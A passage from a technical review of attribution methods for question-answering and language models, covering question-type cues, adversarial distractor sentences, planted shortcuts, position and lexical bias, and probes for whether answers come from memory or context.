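In each model, one of these heads concentrated its attention on the answer span, while others spread theirs more widely. The researchers used this head as an attribution method that needs no extra run of the model. On HotpotQA, Natural Questions and a version of Natural Questions with changed answers, this method found the marked source of the answer more accurately than gradients, text similarity or asking the model to name its source.

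A language model has no start and end scores, so its emphasis on the answer span can't come from an output layer that reads those positions. The head-replacement experiment shows that the model needs these heads to copy the answer. This makes it more plausible that BERT's emphasis on the answer is also partly genuine, but it provides little evidence about supporting words, which Basu and colleagues didn't count separately.

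Their method can also highlight an answer that the model doesn't use. In a second set of passages, the researchers replaced the answer with meaningless text, such as a dash. The models then answered from what they had learned in training, but the same head still attended strongly to the place where the passage's answer should have been. When the researchers increased the attention to that position in several important layers, the models copied the passage's text in 92% of cases.

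## What attributions highlight in the question

Question-type cues are words or phrases, like "when" or "how many", that indicate what kind of answer is wanted. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues looked for these cues with a small network that only classified questions by answer type, such as number, date or yes/no. They trained it on questions from WikiTableQuestions, a dataset about Wikipedia tables, and computed integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline. They wanted to see if attributions could suggest new rules like the hand-written ones older systems use to classify questions.

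The scores largely matched familiar rules, such as "how many" for a number, and suggested "total number" as another trigger. The word "charles" was an accidental trigger. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", it counted as evidence for a yes/no question, probably because the name was more common in yes/no questions than in others in the training data. Replacing it with another name would show whether the model depended on it, but the paper reports no such test.

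High scores for question-type cues are unsurprising here, because the model outputs only the answer type. A reading-comprehension model has to choose a particular date or number, so it should also need other words.

### Questions about images and tables

In 2018, Mudrakarta and colleagues studied three models that answered questions about images, tables and passages. They computed integrated gradients with an empty question as the baseline, then edited the questions to check what the scores suggested.

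The image model chose among 3,000 possible answers and was right 61.1% of the time. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly answered "very". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attribution scores. The answer was still "very" when "spherical" replaced "symmetrical", and even when the question was how fast the bricks were speaking.

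To measure this over the whole dataset, they ranked words by how often each was a top-scoring word in its question. The first six were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". They then deleted all but the highest-ranked words from every question. When "color" was the only word kept, the model retained more than half of its original accuracy.

This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the model could guess some answers from the image alone. With empty questions, it was still right about 27% of the time, which is 44.3% of its original accuracy. The word "color" only had to add about 3.5 percentage points to bring the model to half of its original accuracy, or about 31%.

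Two other tests are more informative. In one, the researchers replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun that usually had a low attribution score, such as "childhood" or "tweet". The model kept the same answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. In the other, they put a phrase with no real content in front of every question. They tried six phrases, three of which contained generic words with high scores.

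| Phrase before the question | High-scoring words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.1% |
| in not a lot of words | yes | 35.5% |
| in not many words | yes | 32.5% |
| what is the answer to | yes | 31.7% |
| tell me | no | 51.3% |
| answer this | no | 55.7% |
| answer this for me | no | 49.8% |

"In not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, so length can't explain the 17-point difference between them. This is good evidence that the image model was sensitive to generic words and that their high scores were not just an artifact of the method.

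The table model, Neural Programmer, answers a question by choosing a sequence of four operations and the columns to apply them to. For "which nation earned the most gold medals", one of the operations it chose was "first", which selects the top row. Its answer was correct only because the table listed the nations in order of rank. The model's accuracy on WikiTableQuestions was 33.5%, and it fell to 23% when the tables' rows were rearranged.

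This model kept more than half of its accuracy when only five vocabulary items were left in the questions: "many", "number", "after", "total" and a marker that the software adds when the question matches something in the table. The model also still received a separate input that measures how well the question matches each column, so it had more information than those five items.

Some of the model's choices depended on words with almost no content. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation "next", and deleting "at" made the answer wrong. Removing such words from the questions the model had answered correctly lowered its overall accuracy to 28.5%. Adding "in not many words" to the end of every question lowered it to 11.2%, while adding "do you know" lowered it only to 29.5%.

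### Misleading sentences in passages

The passage model had an F1 of 84.6 on SQuAD, but Mudrakarta and colleagues found that it, too, often ignored words that should matter. To test this, they used AddSent, a method from Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. AddSent adds a sentence to the passage that resembles an answer to the question but doesn't answer it. It works in four steps:

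1. Change the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the correct one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
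4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

This produces up to five versions of the sentence, and AddSent uses the one that leads to the model's worst answer. Across sixteen models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human readers' F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because of ordinary mistakes, which are more likely to show up when only the worst of several answers counts. With one randomly chosen sentence, human F1 was 89.2.

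Mudrakarta and colleagues first examined 100 of these examples. One question asked whom Kubiak replaced after Super Bowl XXIV. "Super" had a low attribution score, and a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" misled the model. Another question asked about Victoria's economic rank in Australia, and "Australia" had a high score. A sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand didn't change the model's answer, but a version of that sentence that kept "Australia" did.

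This pattern was then tested on 1,000 cases that the model had originally answered correctly. The added sentence misled the model in 508 of them. The attack failed in 63% of cases where a high-scoring noun or adjective was missing from the added sentence, and in 40% of the other cases.

These percentages imply groups of about 400 and 600 cases. Predicting each outcome from the missing word would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 51% for always predicting that the attack succeeds. The scores therefore help only a little in predicting how the model will respond to a new sentence.

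Even this modest result has another possible explanation. Jia and Liang found that models resist AddSent more often when the question is short. For one model, 32.7% of the questions it still answered correctly had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. They explain that changing one word of a short question may leave the added sentence with nothing relevant. A sentence that lacks many of the question's words is also more likely to lack a high-scoring one, so even random scores could produce a difference in the same direction. Mudrakarta and colleagues don't report a fair control, which would compare sentences that lack the same number of question words, some missing a high-scoring noun and others a low-scoring one.

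They also rewrote five unsuccessful sentences to keep high-scoring words, and all five then misled the model. But they also moved three of these sentences to the start of the passage. One question was what period was 2.5 million years ago. The unsuccessful sentence contains "2.5 billion" and the successful one "1.5 billion", so the successful version has less in common with the question. The new position may explain why it worked.

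The AddSent test provides some support for the scores of nouns and adjectives, but it can't support those of question-type cues because the fake answer is always meant to have the right type.

### Why question-type cues score high

A question-type cue such as "when" rules out every candidate answer of the wrong kind, which in a short passage may leave only one. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SQuAD: "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage contains only one date, November 2014, and their model gave this answer even with the question reduced to "When".

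When a passage contains several dates, the model needs more than the expected answer type to choose between them. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) describes a simple rule for picking a candidate of the expected type that is close to important question words. One of the paper's questions asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage gives three date ranges, each in brackets after the name of a building. "When" narrows the answer to these three, and the name of the church picks out 1688–1692.

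They judged by hand that this rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers from their model, FastQA, and directly explained about 35 of 55 errors. An answer that fits the rule doesn't prove that the model followed it, but the rule would explain why question-type cues matter so much on SQuAD.

The number of candidates can change a cue's score even if the model always uses the cue in the same way. To see this, take a toy model that gives each candidate answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. "When" adds 4 to the score of every date, and "open" adds 2 to the score of the date after "opened in". The question is "When did the bridge open?", and the two passages are:

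- One date: "The bridge opened in 1932. It cost six million pounds."
- Three dates: "Work began in 1924. The bridge opened in 1932 and closed in 1971. It cost six million pounds."

Let $w$ and $o$ be 1 if "When" and "open" are present and 0 if they are missing. The probabilities of "1932" in the two passages are

$$p_{\text{one}} = \frac{e^{4w+2o}}{e^{4w+2o} + 1}, \qquad p_{\text{three}} = \frac{e^{4w+2o}}{e^{4w+2o} + 2e^{4w} + 1}$$

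The 1 in each denominator stands for "six million pounds", and $2e^{4w}$ stands for the other two dates. The table shows these probabilities and the integrated gradients, with an empty question as the baseline.

| | One date | Three dates |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither word | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| With "When" only | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| With "open" only | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| With both | 0.998 | 0.79 |
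| Attribution to "When" | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Attribution to "open" | 0.17 | 0.45 |

If the passage has one date, "When" is almost enough to identify the answer, and it gets twice the attribution of "open". If the passage has three dates, "When" only rules out the price, and "open" gets five times the attribution of "When". The model is the same in both cases, so a high average attribution for question-type cues over a dataset may reflect how many passages have only one candidate of the right type.

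A high score for "When" also doesn't show whether a model can use "open". The toy model can. A model that ignored "open" would do just as well on the first passage, with a probability of 0.98, but would have to guess among the dates in the second. To tell these models apart, one could group questions by the number of candidates of the right type and compare attributions between groups. If "When" still dominates in passages with many dates, the model is probably neglecting the rest of the question.

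### Does integrated gradients overstate them?

The emphasis on question-type cues could also come partly from the attribution method. For example, an image model might answer "yes" to the baseline, an empty question, and "red" to the full question. Much of this change is in the type of answer, so "color" will get a lot of credit even if the model uses the other words to decide which object to look at. The word ranking by Mudrakarta and colleagues covers only questions that changed the image model's answer from the one it gave to the empty question.

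Zhuo and Ge make a more direct criticism. They trained a classifier on TREC, a set of questions with six answer types, and compared standard integrated gradients with their own method, IG². Their method builds its baseline by moving the input towards a question of another type. In the examples they show, the standard method gave high scores to all the interrogative words, while IG² kept high scores for "where" and "who" but gave much lower ones to "what", "which" and "how". Zhuo and Ge consider this more accurate, because "where" nearly always asks for a place, while "what" can introduce almost any type of question.

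This argument relies on human judgment of which words *should* matter, so it mainly shows that the IG² scores are more plausible. TREC has no correct attributions to compare with. Zhuo and Ge also report two measures based on the classifier's behavior. One adds words to an empty input, highest score first, and the other deletes them from the full question. Both measure the area under the curve of the predicted type's probability.

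| Method | Adding words (higher is better) | Deleting words (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.909 | 0.189 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.937 | 0.159 |
| Integrated gradients, real questions as baselines | 0.940 | 0.141 |
| IG² | 0.942 | 0.140 |

IG² is only slightly better than the standard method, and nearly all of its advantage in the deletion test disappears when integrated gradients uses real questions as baselines. So the choice of baseline seems to matter more here than the path. The measures evaluate the ranking of all the words in a question, so we can't use them to determine which method is right about "what".

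Both methods could be right about "what". Suppose that a classifier gives each of the six types a probability of 1/6 when the question is empty, and that "what" rules out two of them, people and places. Each of the other four then rises to 1/4. So "what" is evidence for all four types compared with an empty question, but not compared with another question that starts with "what". A zero baseline is closer to the first comparison, and a baseline built from a real question is closer to the second. Standard integrated gradients overstates the role of "what" only if we read its score as the reason the model chose one of the four types over the others.

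The added phrases show that the attributions for the image model at least partly reflected what it relied on. Mudrakarta and colleagues didn't run the same test on their passage model, so we have less reason to trust its high attribution scores for "when" or "how many".

### Language models

There is little direct evidence about question-type cues in today's large language models. Recent studies have mostly looked at other parts of the prompt, such as labels, function words and grammatical patterns.

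Shilpika and colleagues gave small language models (up to 1.7 billion parameters) a short passage about the Cassini space probe and the question "When was the Cassini launched?" The label "Question" before the question received a high attribution score. For one Llama model, part of the label "Passage" had a negative score because the model's response would have been more likely if the label had been "Sentence".

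When the researchers made this change, the response began "The answer is 1997", whereas the original had repeated "1997" and then started to discuss grammar. Even the nonsense label "Passentence" had the same effect, so the label did influence the response. But the model gave the right year each time. The scores explain the probability of the entire response, so a label can score high because it affects the wording, even if it has no effect on the year.

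*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a prompt word's effect on the next word the model writes from its effect on the whole response. A word can have either effect without the other. An attribution for "When" could therefore be quite different depending on whether it explains the date alone or a full sentence containing the date.

Deletion experiments suggest we shouldn't dismiss a high attribution score just because the word seems uninformative. In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025), removing "the" had almost no effect on question answering, but removing "a" made the results worse. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that deleting function words and punctuation consistently lowered accuracy, especially on a test that requires models to find facts in a long text. These deletions weren't limited to the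 question, so they don't isolate the effect of its wording.

A model might also respond to the grammatical pattern of a whole sentence instead of to a single cue. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, give the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Where is Paris undefined?" To study this under controlled conditions, they trained OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements linking pairs such as a city and its country. Each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern. They then changed the wording and measured how often the models still completed the pair correctly. These are the results for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

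| Wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 |
| Words with the opposite meaning | 0.93 |
| Random words in the same pattern | 0.13 |
| Pattern from another kind of fact | 0.40 |

Reversing the meaning had almost no effect on accuracy, while using the wrong pattern more than halved it. But the pattern wasn't enough by itself, since the model usually failed when the words were random.

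Shaib and colleagues deliberately created the link between patterns and facts, and their models answered from memory rather than from a passage. The training sentences were statements, so the experiment doesn't test question words. But if reading models learn similar patterns from questions, single-word scores could be misleading. A high score for "Where" might be its share of the credit for a pattern such as "Where is … located?", and the word might have much less effect in a question with a different structure.

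## Biases that come from the attribution method

A full stop can get a high score because the model relies on it, or because the method tends to give full stops high scores whatever the model does. A method may also favor the first word of every input. Researchers call such tendencies lexical bias if they are for certain words and position bias if they are for certain places in the input.

### Separating the method from the model

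One check is to run several methods on the same model and input, so that any difference in the scores must come from the methods. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review classified by BERT. The word "eastwood" gets the highest score of all words from the plain gradient, the lowest from gradient times input and LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that the model has learned to associate actors' names with good reviews could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

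Disagreement between methods doesn't show which one is wrong, and some of it is legitimate because gradient and removal methods measure different things. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because several gradient methods share most of their calculation and can share a bias.

A stricter check requires a model whose behavior we already know. Bastings and colleagues create one by planting a shortcut, an artificial word that they add to some training examples and that alone determines the label. BERT models trained on this data were right on 99.9% of test examples containing a shortcut, while models trained on the original data were right on 50%, no better than chance. The models trained with shortcuts must therefore use the planted words, and a faithful method should rank those words at the top. Some popular versions of the methods did poorly even with simple shortcuts.

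The opposite approach is to train the model on random labels, so that it has nothing to learn. No word or position should then get the highest score more often than any other. If some still do, either the attribution method is biased or the model has come to rely on them by chance.

### Six methods on random labels

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, combined both checks. They built three datasets of 20-token sequences with random labels, each with 8,000 training and 1,000 test examples:

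- random mixtures of "table", "the" and full stops,
- random mixtures of full stops and commas,
- random orderings of a set of punctuation marks, each used once.

They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a version from 2024 with a different way of encoding positions, ten times each with different random seeds. As intended, the models' F1 scores stayed near chance, between 0.33 and 0.55. The researchers then applied six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP called Partition SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, and integrated gradients with and without a final multiplication by the input. (The version without it appears to be the averaged gradient alone.)

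For each test example, they recorded only the token with the highest score. This gives two distributions for each method and model, one over the 20 positions and one over the kinds of token. All three of their measures compare such distributions using the Jensen–Shannon distance. It is the square root of the divergence that Ramnath and colleagues used to compare BERT's layers, and it also ranges from 0 to 1:

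$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

- Bias-cons is the average distance between two of the ten training runs, over all 45 pairs. A high value means that the method's preferences change with the random seed.
- Bias-agg is the distance between the method's distribution, pooled over the ten runs, and a uniform one.
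- Bias-attr is the average distance between one method's pooled distribution and those of the other five methods on the same model.

If a method picked the first of the 20 tokens 60% of the time and the other 19 equally often, its position Bias-agg would be 0.53. If it picked the first token 76% of the time, Bias-agg would be 0.66. The table shows Bias-agg for BERT before the slash and for ModernBERT after it.

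| Method | Position: words | Position: stops and commas | Position: punctuation | Lexical: words | Lexical: stops and commas | Lexical: punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | .19 / .22 | .26 / .26 | .23 / .10 | .09 / .03 | .02 / .05 | .19 / .22 |
| LIME | .15 / .12 | .23 / .07 | .24 / .03 | .03 / .05 | .03 / .03 | .20 / .23 |
| Plain gradient | .39 / .24 | .53 / .66 | .44 / .05 | .04 / .30 | .06 / .01 | .34 / .56 |
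| Gradient times input | .18 / .11 | .37 / .36 | .30 / .05 | .02 / .16 | .06 / .04 | .16 / .34 |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied | .15 / .07 | .11 / .16 | .23 / .04 | .03 / .14 | .02 / .10 | .07 / .18 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied | .17 / .11 | .31 / .34 | .31 / .09 | .12 / .21 | .04 / .11 | .19 / .21 |
| Average | .21 / .15 | .31 / .31 | .30 / .06 | .05 / .15 | .04 / .06 | .19 / .29 |

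The plain gradient has the strongest position bias in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. On ModernBERT with full stops and commas, it strongly favors the first token. In the same setting, integrated gradients without the multiplication selects positions more evenly but selects full stops more often than commas.

ModernBERT has lower position bias in 13 of 18 comparisons, and BERT has lower lexical bias in 15. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off between position bias and lexical bias, but two models are too few to establish one. The maximum score differs between the lexical columns, since a method that always picked the same kind of token would score 0.56 with two kinds of token and 0.68 with three.

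On Bias-attr, the plain gradient again stands out for position, with the highest value in five of six cases (0.19 to 0.51). In all six cases, the method whose choice of position differs most from the others is also the furthest from uniform. Kamp and colleagues take this as a sign that an outlying explanation is more likely to be biased. But if most methods are fairly close to uniform, the one furthest from uniform will usually also be furthest from the others, so the two measures are hardly independent.

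A low Bias-agg isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a method that picked tokens at random would score almost 0, the best possible result. LIME's low values on ModernBERT could arise this way. LIME fits its scores to random removals, and the fit is mostly noise if the removals barely change the output.

### How much of this bias belongs to the model?

Kamp and colleagues expect the bias to come from the methods, because they removed every reason for the models to prefer a word or position. But their results suggest that the models contribute too. The difference between runs in position bias (Bias-cons) averages 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, while by a rough calculation two runs of 1,000 random choices would differ by about 0.08. A statistical test confirmed that the runs differ by more than chance in every combination of model, method and dataset. All ten runs use the same method,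 so most of the variation must come from the trained models or, for LIME, from its random sampling.

The output of a model trained on random labels can still depend on the input. The model starts with what it learned in pre-training, it may memorize some of the 8,000 training examples, and its new output layer begins with random weights. Test accuracy at chance shows only that the outputs don't match the labels, so it doesn't rule out this dependence. If the output depends slightly more on the first token than on the tenth, a method that highlights the first token is right.

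The methods also had only tiny effects to explain. On the punctuation dataset, removing the top-scoring token changed the probability of the correct label by 0.01 or less on average for all six methods. These small effects are also why sufficiency and comprehensiveness failed to single out the plain gradient as the most biased method. Some token always gets the highest score, even if no token matters. In a model that depends strongly on certain words, a method's small preference for the first position may matter little, and we can't tell from this experiment how large that preference would be compared with a real signal.

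The experiment also doesn't tell us directly about reading comprehension, because a classifier produces one label for the whole sequence, whereas a span model scores every passage word as a possible start or end. One could adapt the experiment by training a span model on SQuAD passages with randomly chosen answer spans. If attributions still favored the words around whatever span the model picked, we would not need to assume that properly trained models are reading the passage to explain why their attributions emphasize supporting words.

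### A task with something to learn

Kamp and colleagues then trained the same models to detect statements of cause and effect. Each input joined three sentences on topics such as climate change and traffic. Either all three expressed a causal relation or none did. Every trio appeared in all six possible orders, so each sentence was first, second and third equally often. Without position bias, the top-scoring word should therefore be in the first, second and third sentences a third of the time each.

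Both models learned the task almost perfectly, with F1 scores above 0.98. The methods now often highlighted sensible words. On BERT, LIME mostly highlighted causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken". On ModernBERT, integrated gradients highlighted some causal verbs but also punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "climate".

The biases were much smaller than on random labels. BERT's attributions slightly favored the last sentence, especially in inputs without causal relations. ModernBERT's Bias-agg was only 0.01 to 0.03 on those inputs, but on causal inputs it ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for Partition SHAP. With three places, 0.11 corresponds to shares of roughly 23%, 33% and 44%. On causal inputs, integrated gradients replaced the plain gradient as the most biased method on BERT, and Partition SHAP replaced it on ModernBERT. Ranking methods by their bias on artificial data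 is therefore a poor guide to which method to avoid on a real task.

BERT's preference for the last sentence could also come from the model rather than the attribution method. One could test this by combining one causal sentence with two others and moving it from first to last. If the model's confidence rises, the model gives more weight to the end of the text.

### Full stops and commas in answerable questions

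*Applying Multilingual Models to Question Answering (QA)* (San Joaquin and Skubacz, 2022) reports a lexical pattern closer to reading comprehension. The researchers trained a BERT-based classifier to predict whether a passage answers a question and applied integrated gradients to five random examples of each class. Full stops and commas were among the highest-scoring tokens for answerable questions. When the researchers replaced every full stop with a question mark and every comma with a dash, the classifier became less confident on many answerable examples and misclassified some.

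Five examples are too few to establish a general pattern. The replacement also turns every statement in the passage into a question, which might lower the classifier's confidence regardless of what the attributions highlighted. A control would replace the same number of common tokens that have low attribution scores. The observation fits De Cao and colleagues' finding that BERT needs punctuation until late in its layers, but it would also fit an attribution method that favors full stops.

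### Position preferences that word scores hide

Conversely, a model can have a strong preference that the attributions don't reveal. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, produced such a model by training BERT only on the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answer is in the passage's first sentence. Its F1 was 85.8 on test questions with answers in the first sentence but 12.1 on the rest. The same happened with XLNet, a related model that encodes the distance between words instead of their absolute positions. The table shows F1 on all test questions for models trained on the same number of examples.

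| Training data | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of SQuAD | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Answers in the first sentence only | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| Same, with passages cut to that sentence | 81.2 | 82.8 |
| Same, with sentences shuffled | 81.9 | 86.2 |
| Same, with a correction for position | 81.6 | 79.2 |

Cutting the passages helps even though the models then never see an answer outside the first sentence, probably because they also never see later sentences without the answer and so don't learn to reject them. The correction in the last row adds a term for the first sentence to the model's scores during training. This term accounts for the answers' position, so the model has to learn the rest of the task from the words. The researchers remove the term for testing.

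BERT trained on all of SQuAD doesn't have this problem, although about a third of its training answers are in the first sentence. Its F1 was 88.7 on first-sentence answers and 88.6 on the others.

A heat map can hide a model's bias toward the first sentence. Suppose a model reads the passage "Work began in 1924. The bridge opened in 1932." and the question "When did the bridge open?" The words give "1924" a start score of 1 and "1932" a score of 4, but the model adds 4 for any position in the first sentence, so it chooses "1924" by 5 to 4. If the baseline input empties the words but keeps their positions, the score of "1924" rises from 4 to 5 along the path from the baseline to the real input, and the attributions of the words add up to 1. The bonus gets no attribution because it is the same in both inputs. A developer would see "When" and "began" highlighted and might conclude that the model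 had confused beginning with opening.

The baseline output contains evidence of the real cause, but attribution software rarely displays it. In that output, "1924" is 4 points ahead of "1932" even without any words. If the baseline instead sets both the word and position vectors to zero, the bonus becomes part of the score for "1924", and the developer still can't tell that it came from the position.

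Relevance propagation can score a token's position separately from the word itself. BERT adds a position vector to each word vector, and Bakish and colleagues divide the relevance of the sum between the two in proportion to their values. Many newer models encode position inside every attention layer, so for them the method collects a separate position score in each layer. But the method then adds the positive word and position scores into one number per token. To find a preference like the one in the biased BERT, a user would have to keep the word and position scores separate and compare many passages.

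Word order causes a similar difficulty. In one shortcut that Bastings and colleagues planted, the label depends on which of two artificial words comes first, and neither word alone predicts it. A perfect method would highlight both words whenever they appear together, but the user couldn't see from the highlights that the order matters. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could recognize even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts.

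### Position effects in language models

Averaging attributions by position can reveal a position preference if every word appears in every position. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) moved a ten-word window along a text one word at a time, so that each word appeared in all ten positions. They applied a method related to integrated gradients, which gives scores at inner layers, to four language models including GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, and averaged the scores for each position.

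In the early layers, the last two words of the window received 30% to 40% of the attribution, whereas an even spread would have given them 20%. Their share grew with depth, and in the final layer nearly all the attribution went to the last word. The averages were almost the same for eight different texts and for a text with its words scrambled, with correlations above 0.99.

Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the pattern comes from the model rather than the text. The results on scrambled text support this, but they can't rule out a bias in the attribution method, because the study used only one. The result for the final layer is unavoidable because a language model computes the next word from the last position's final vector, so no other position can receive attribution there.

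A more direct test is to move the same evidence around and measure accuracy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and put that document in five different positions. In English, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.8 for Qwen3-32B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle. With 500 questions for each position, gaps of two or three points may be partly due to chance.

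Most models still did best with the document at the beginning or the end. The gaps were often larger in other languages, for example 6.2 points in Arabic for DeepSeek-V4. The accuracy of the two DeepSeek models tested varied less when they reasoned at length before answering. Position can matter far more in small models on multiple-choice tasks. With five solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy varied by 56.9 points depending on where the correct option appeared, compared with 2.2 points for GPT-5.2.

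### Facts the model already knows

Scores for the passage also can't directly show the influence of knowledge from training. In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested how attributions change when a model learns facts that are also in its context. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each came with six text segments, three from a collection they later used for training and three from one they held back.

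They scored the segments with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley on three models, trained the models on the first collection, and scored the segments again. The training raised LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy without context from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen 3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

The main measure is how well a question's two rankings of the segments agree. Trinh and colleagues use rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to agreement near the top. For each depth $d$, let $A_d$ be the share of the top $d$ segments that both rankings have in common. For a list of six, the finite formula in *Finding Influential Bloggers* (2015) becomes

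$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{6} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The parameter $p$, called persistence in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024), determines how quickly the weights fall. Trinh and colleagues chose 0.5, so agreement on the first place counts for half, agreement on the top two for a quarter, and so on. Identical rankings score 0.98 by this formula, and merely swapping the top two segments lowers the result to 0.48. Two random rankings have on average $d/6$ of their top $d$ in common, which gives 0.31. (Other ways of treating the end of the list change these figures by less than 0.02.)

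| Method | LLaMA 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The paper calls these values low but gives no chance level. By the estimate above, several are hardly better than random. After training, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also shrank, as expected if the model no longer needed the text. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, because it compares internal vectors instead of measuring the effect of removing text.

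The rankings might disagree for reasons other than the new knowledge. ContextCite and TracLLM can use random samples, so scoring the same model twice might give different rankings. Training on unrelated text might also change the rankings. If the trained model gives a different answer, its scores apply to a different output and should change. Repeating the scoring on an unchanged model and on one trained on unrelated text would show how much of the disagreement comes from the new knowledge.

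Stable rankings can still be wrong, so a second measure tests the top-ranked segments on the original model. It calculates the share of the context's benefit that remains when the model receives only these segments and the share that disappears when they are removed. The score is the square root of the product of the two shares. For example, TracLLM's top segment scored 0.62 on Qwen 3 8B. The segment alone provided 86% of the benefit, but removing it eliminated only 44%, presumably because other segments contained similar information.

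TracLLM had the best score in seven of nine settings, although its rankings were among the least stable. For LLaMA, the figures for three of the four methods are all multiples of one eighth, as they would be if the context had produced a net gain of only eight correct answers, so they may be based on very few questions. If the context seldom affected the answers, the scores would be mostly noise, and the rankings would disagree regardless of what the model had learned.

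A third measure is the harmonic mean of this score and the rank agreement. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.48.

Finally, the researchers tried to use the scores to tell which segments came from the training collection. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for instance, they labeled a segment as a source from the context if its share of the attribution was at least average, and as already known otherwise. Such labels were about as accurate as chance (50%), reaching 52% at best. But the test included only questions that the trained model answered correctly without any context. The model didn't need any of the six segments, so there was little reason to expect the held-back ones to score higher.

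### Does a removable sentence deserve a low score?

An attribution method may give a supporting sentence a low score if the model had learned the fact in training. Whether that score is correct depends on what "contributes" means. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a response, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports it. Under the first definition, the low score is correct because the model's statement comes from its training, not the context.

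Trinh and colleagues adopt the contributive definition but ask for something closer to corroboration, since they want a supporting segment to keep its score after the model has learned the same fact. A score that measures the effect of removing a segment must change when that effect disappears. Their warning still applies to how people use the scores. In their example, a documentation page correctly describes a function in an old version of the software library pandas. If the model already knows the function, a system that discards low-scoring text could remove the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

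Running the model again without the passage makes a low score easier to interpret. If the answer is almost as probable as it was with the full passage, the model didn't need the passage. If the probability falls sharply but every sentence still scores low, the passage probably states the fact more than once.

### Probes for the source of an answer

A model that could answer a question without the passage may still have read the answer in it. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Brink, Boer and Ulmer try to use a model's internal vectors to detect which source it drew on. They trained small classifiers called probes for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

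Each training example lets the model get the answer from only one source, either its memory or the passage. The researchers took names from Wikipedia passages and tested in three ways whether the model could supply each name without the passage. They removed the names it could supply, so those answers had to come from memory, and kept the others in the text, so those answers had to come from the passage. This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each model.

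A linear probe that combined all layers reached an F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 from the vectors at the first word of the response. A slightly more complex probe reached 0.95 to 0.96 at the end of the name. Classifiers given only the text of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording reveals part of the answer but not most of it.

The linear probe also did well on other datasets. It correctly predicted "context" for 92% to 99.6% of SQuAD questions that the models couldn't answer from memory, and "memory" for 95.5% to 99.6% of questions from WebQuestions, which have no passage. A probe that only detected whether there was a passage would also do well on both datasets, so the researchers paired known facts with irrelevant passages. The probe still predicted "memory" in 92% of cases.

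A harder test used irrelevant passages that contained the answer's exact words. The linear probe's score fell to 0.72, and the more complex probe's fell to 0.54, close to chance. Both probes seem to respond partly to whether the answer appears in the text.

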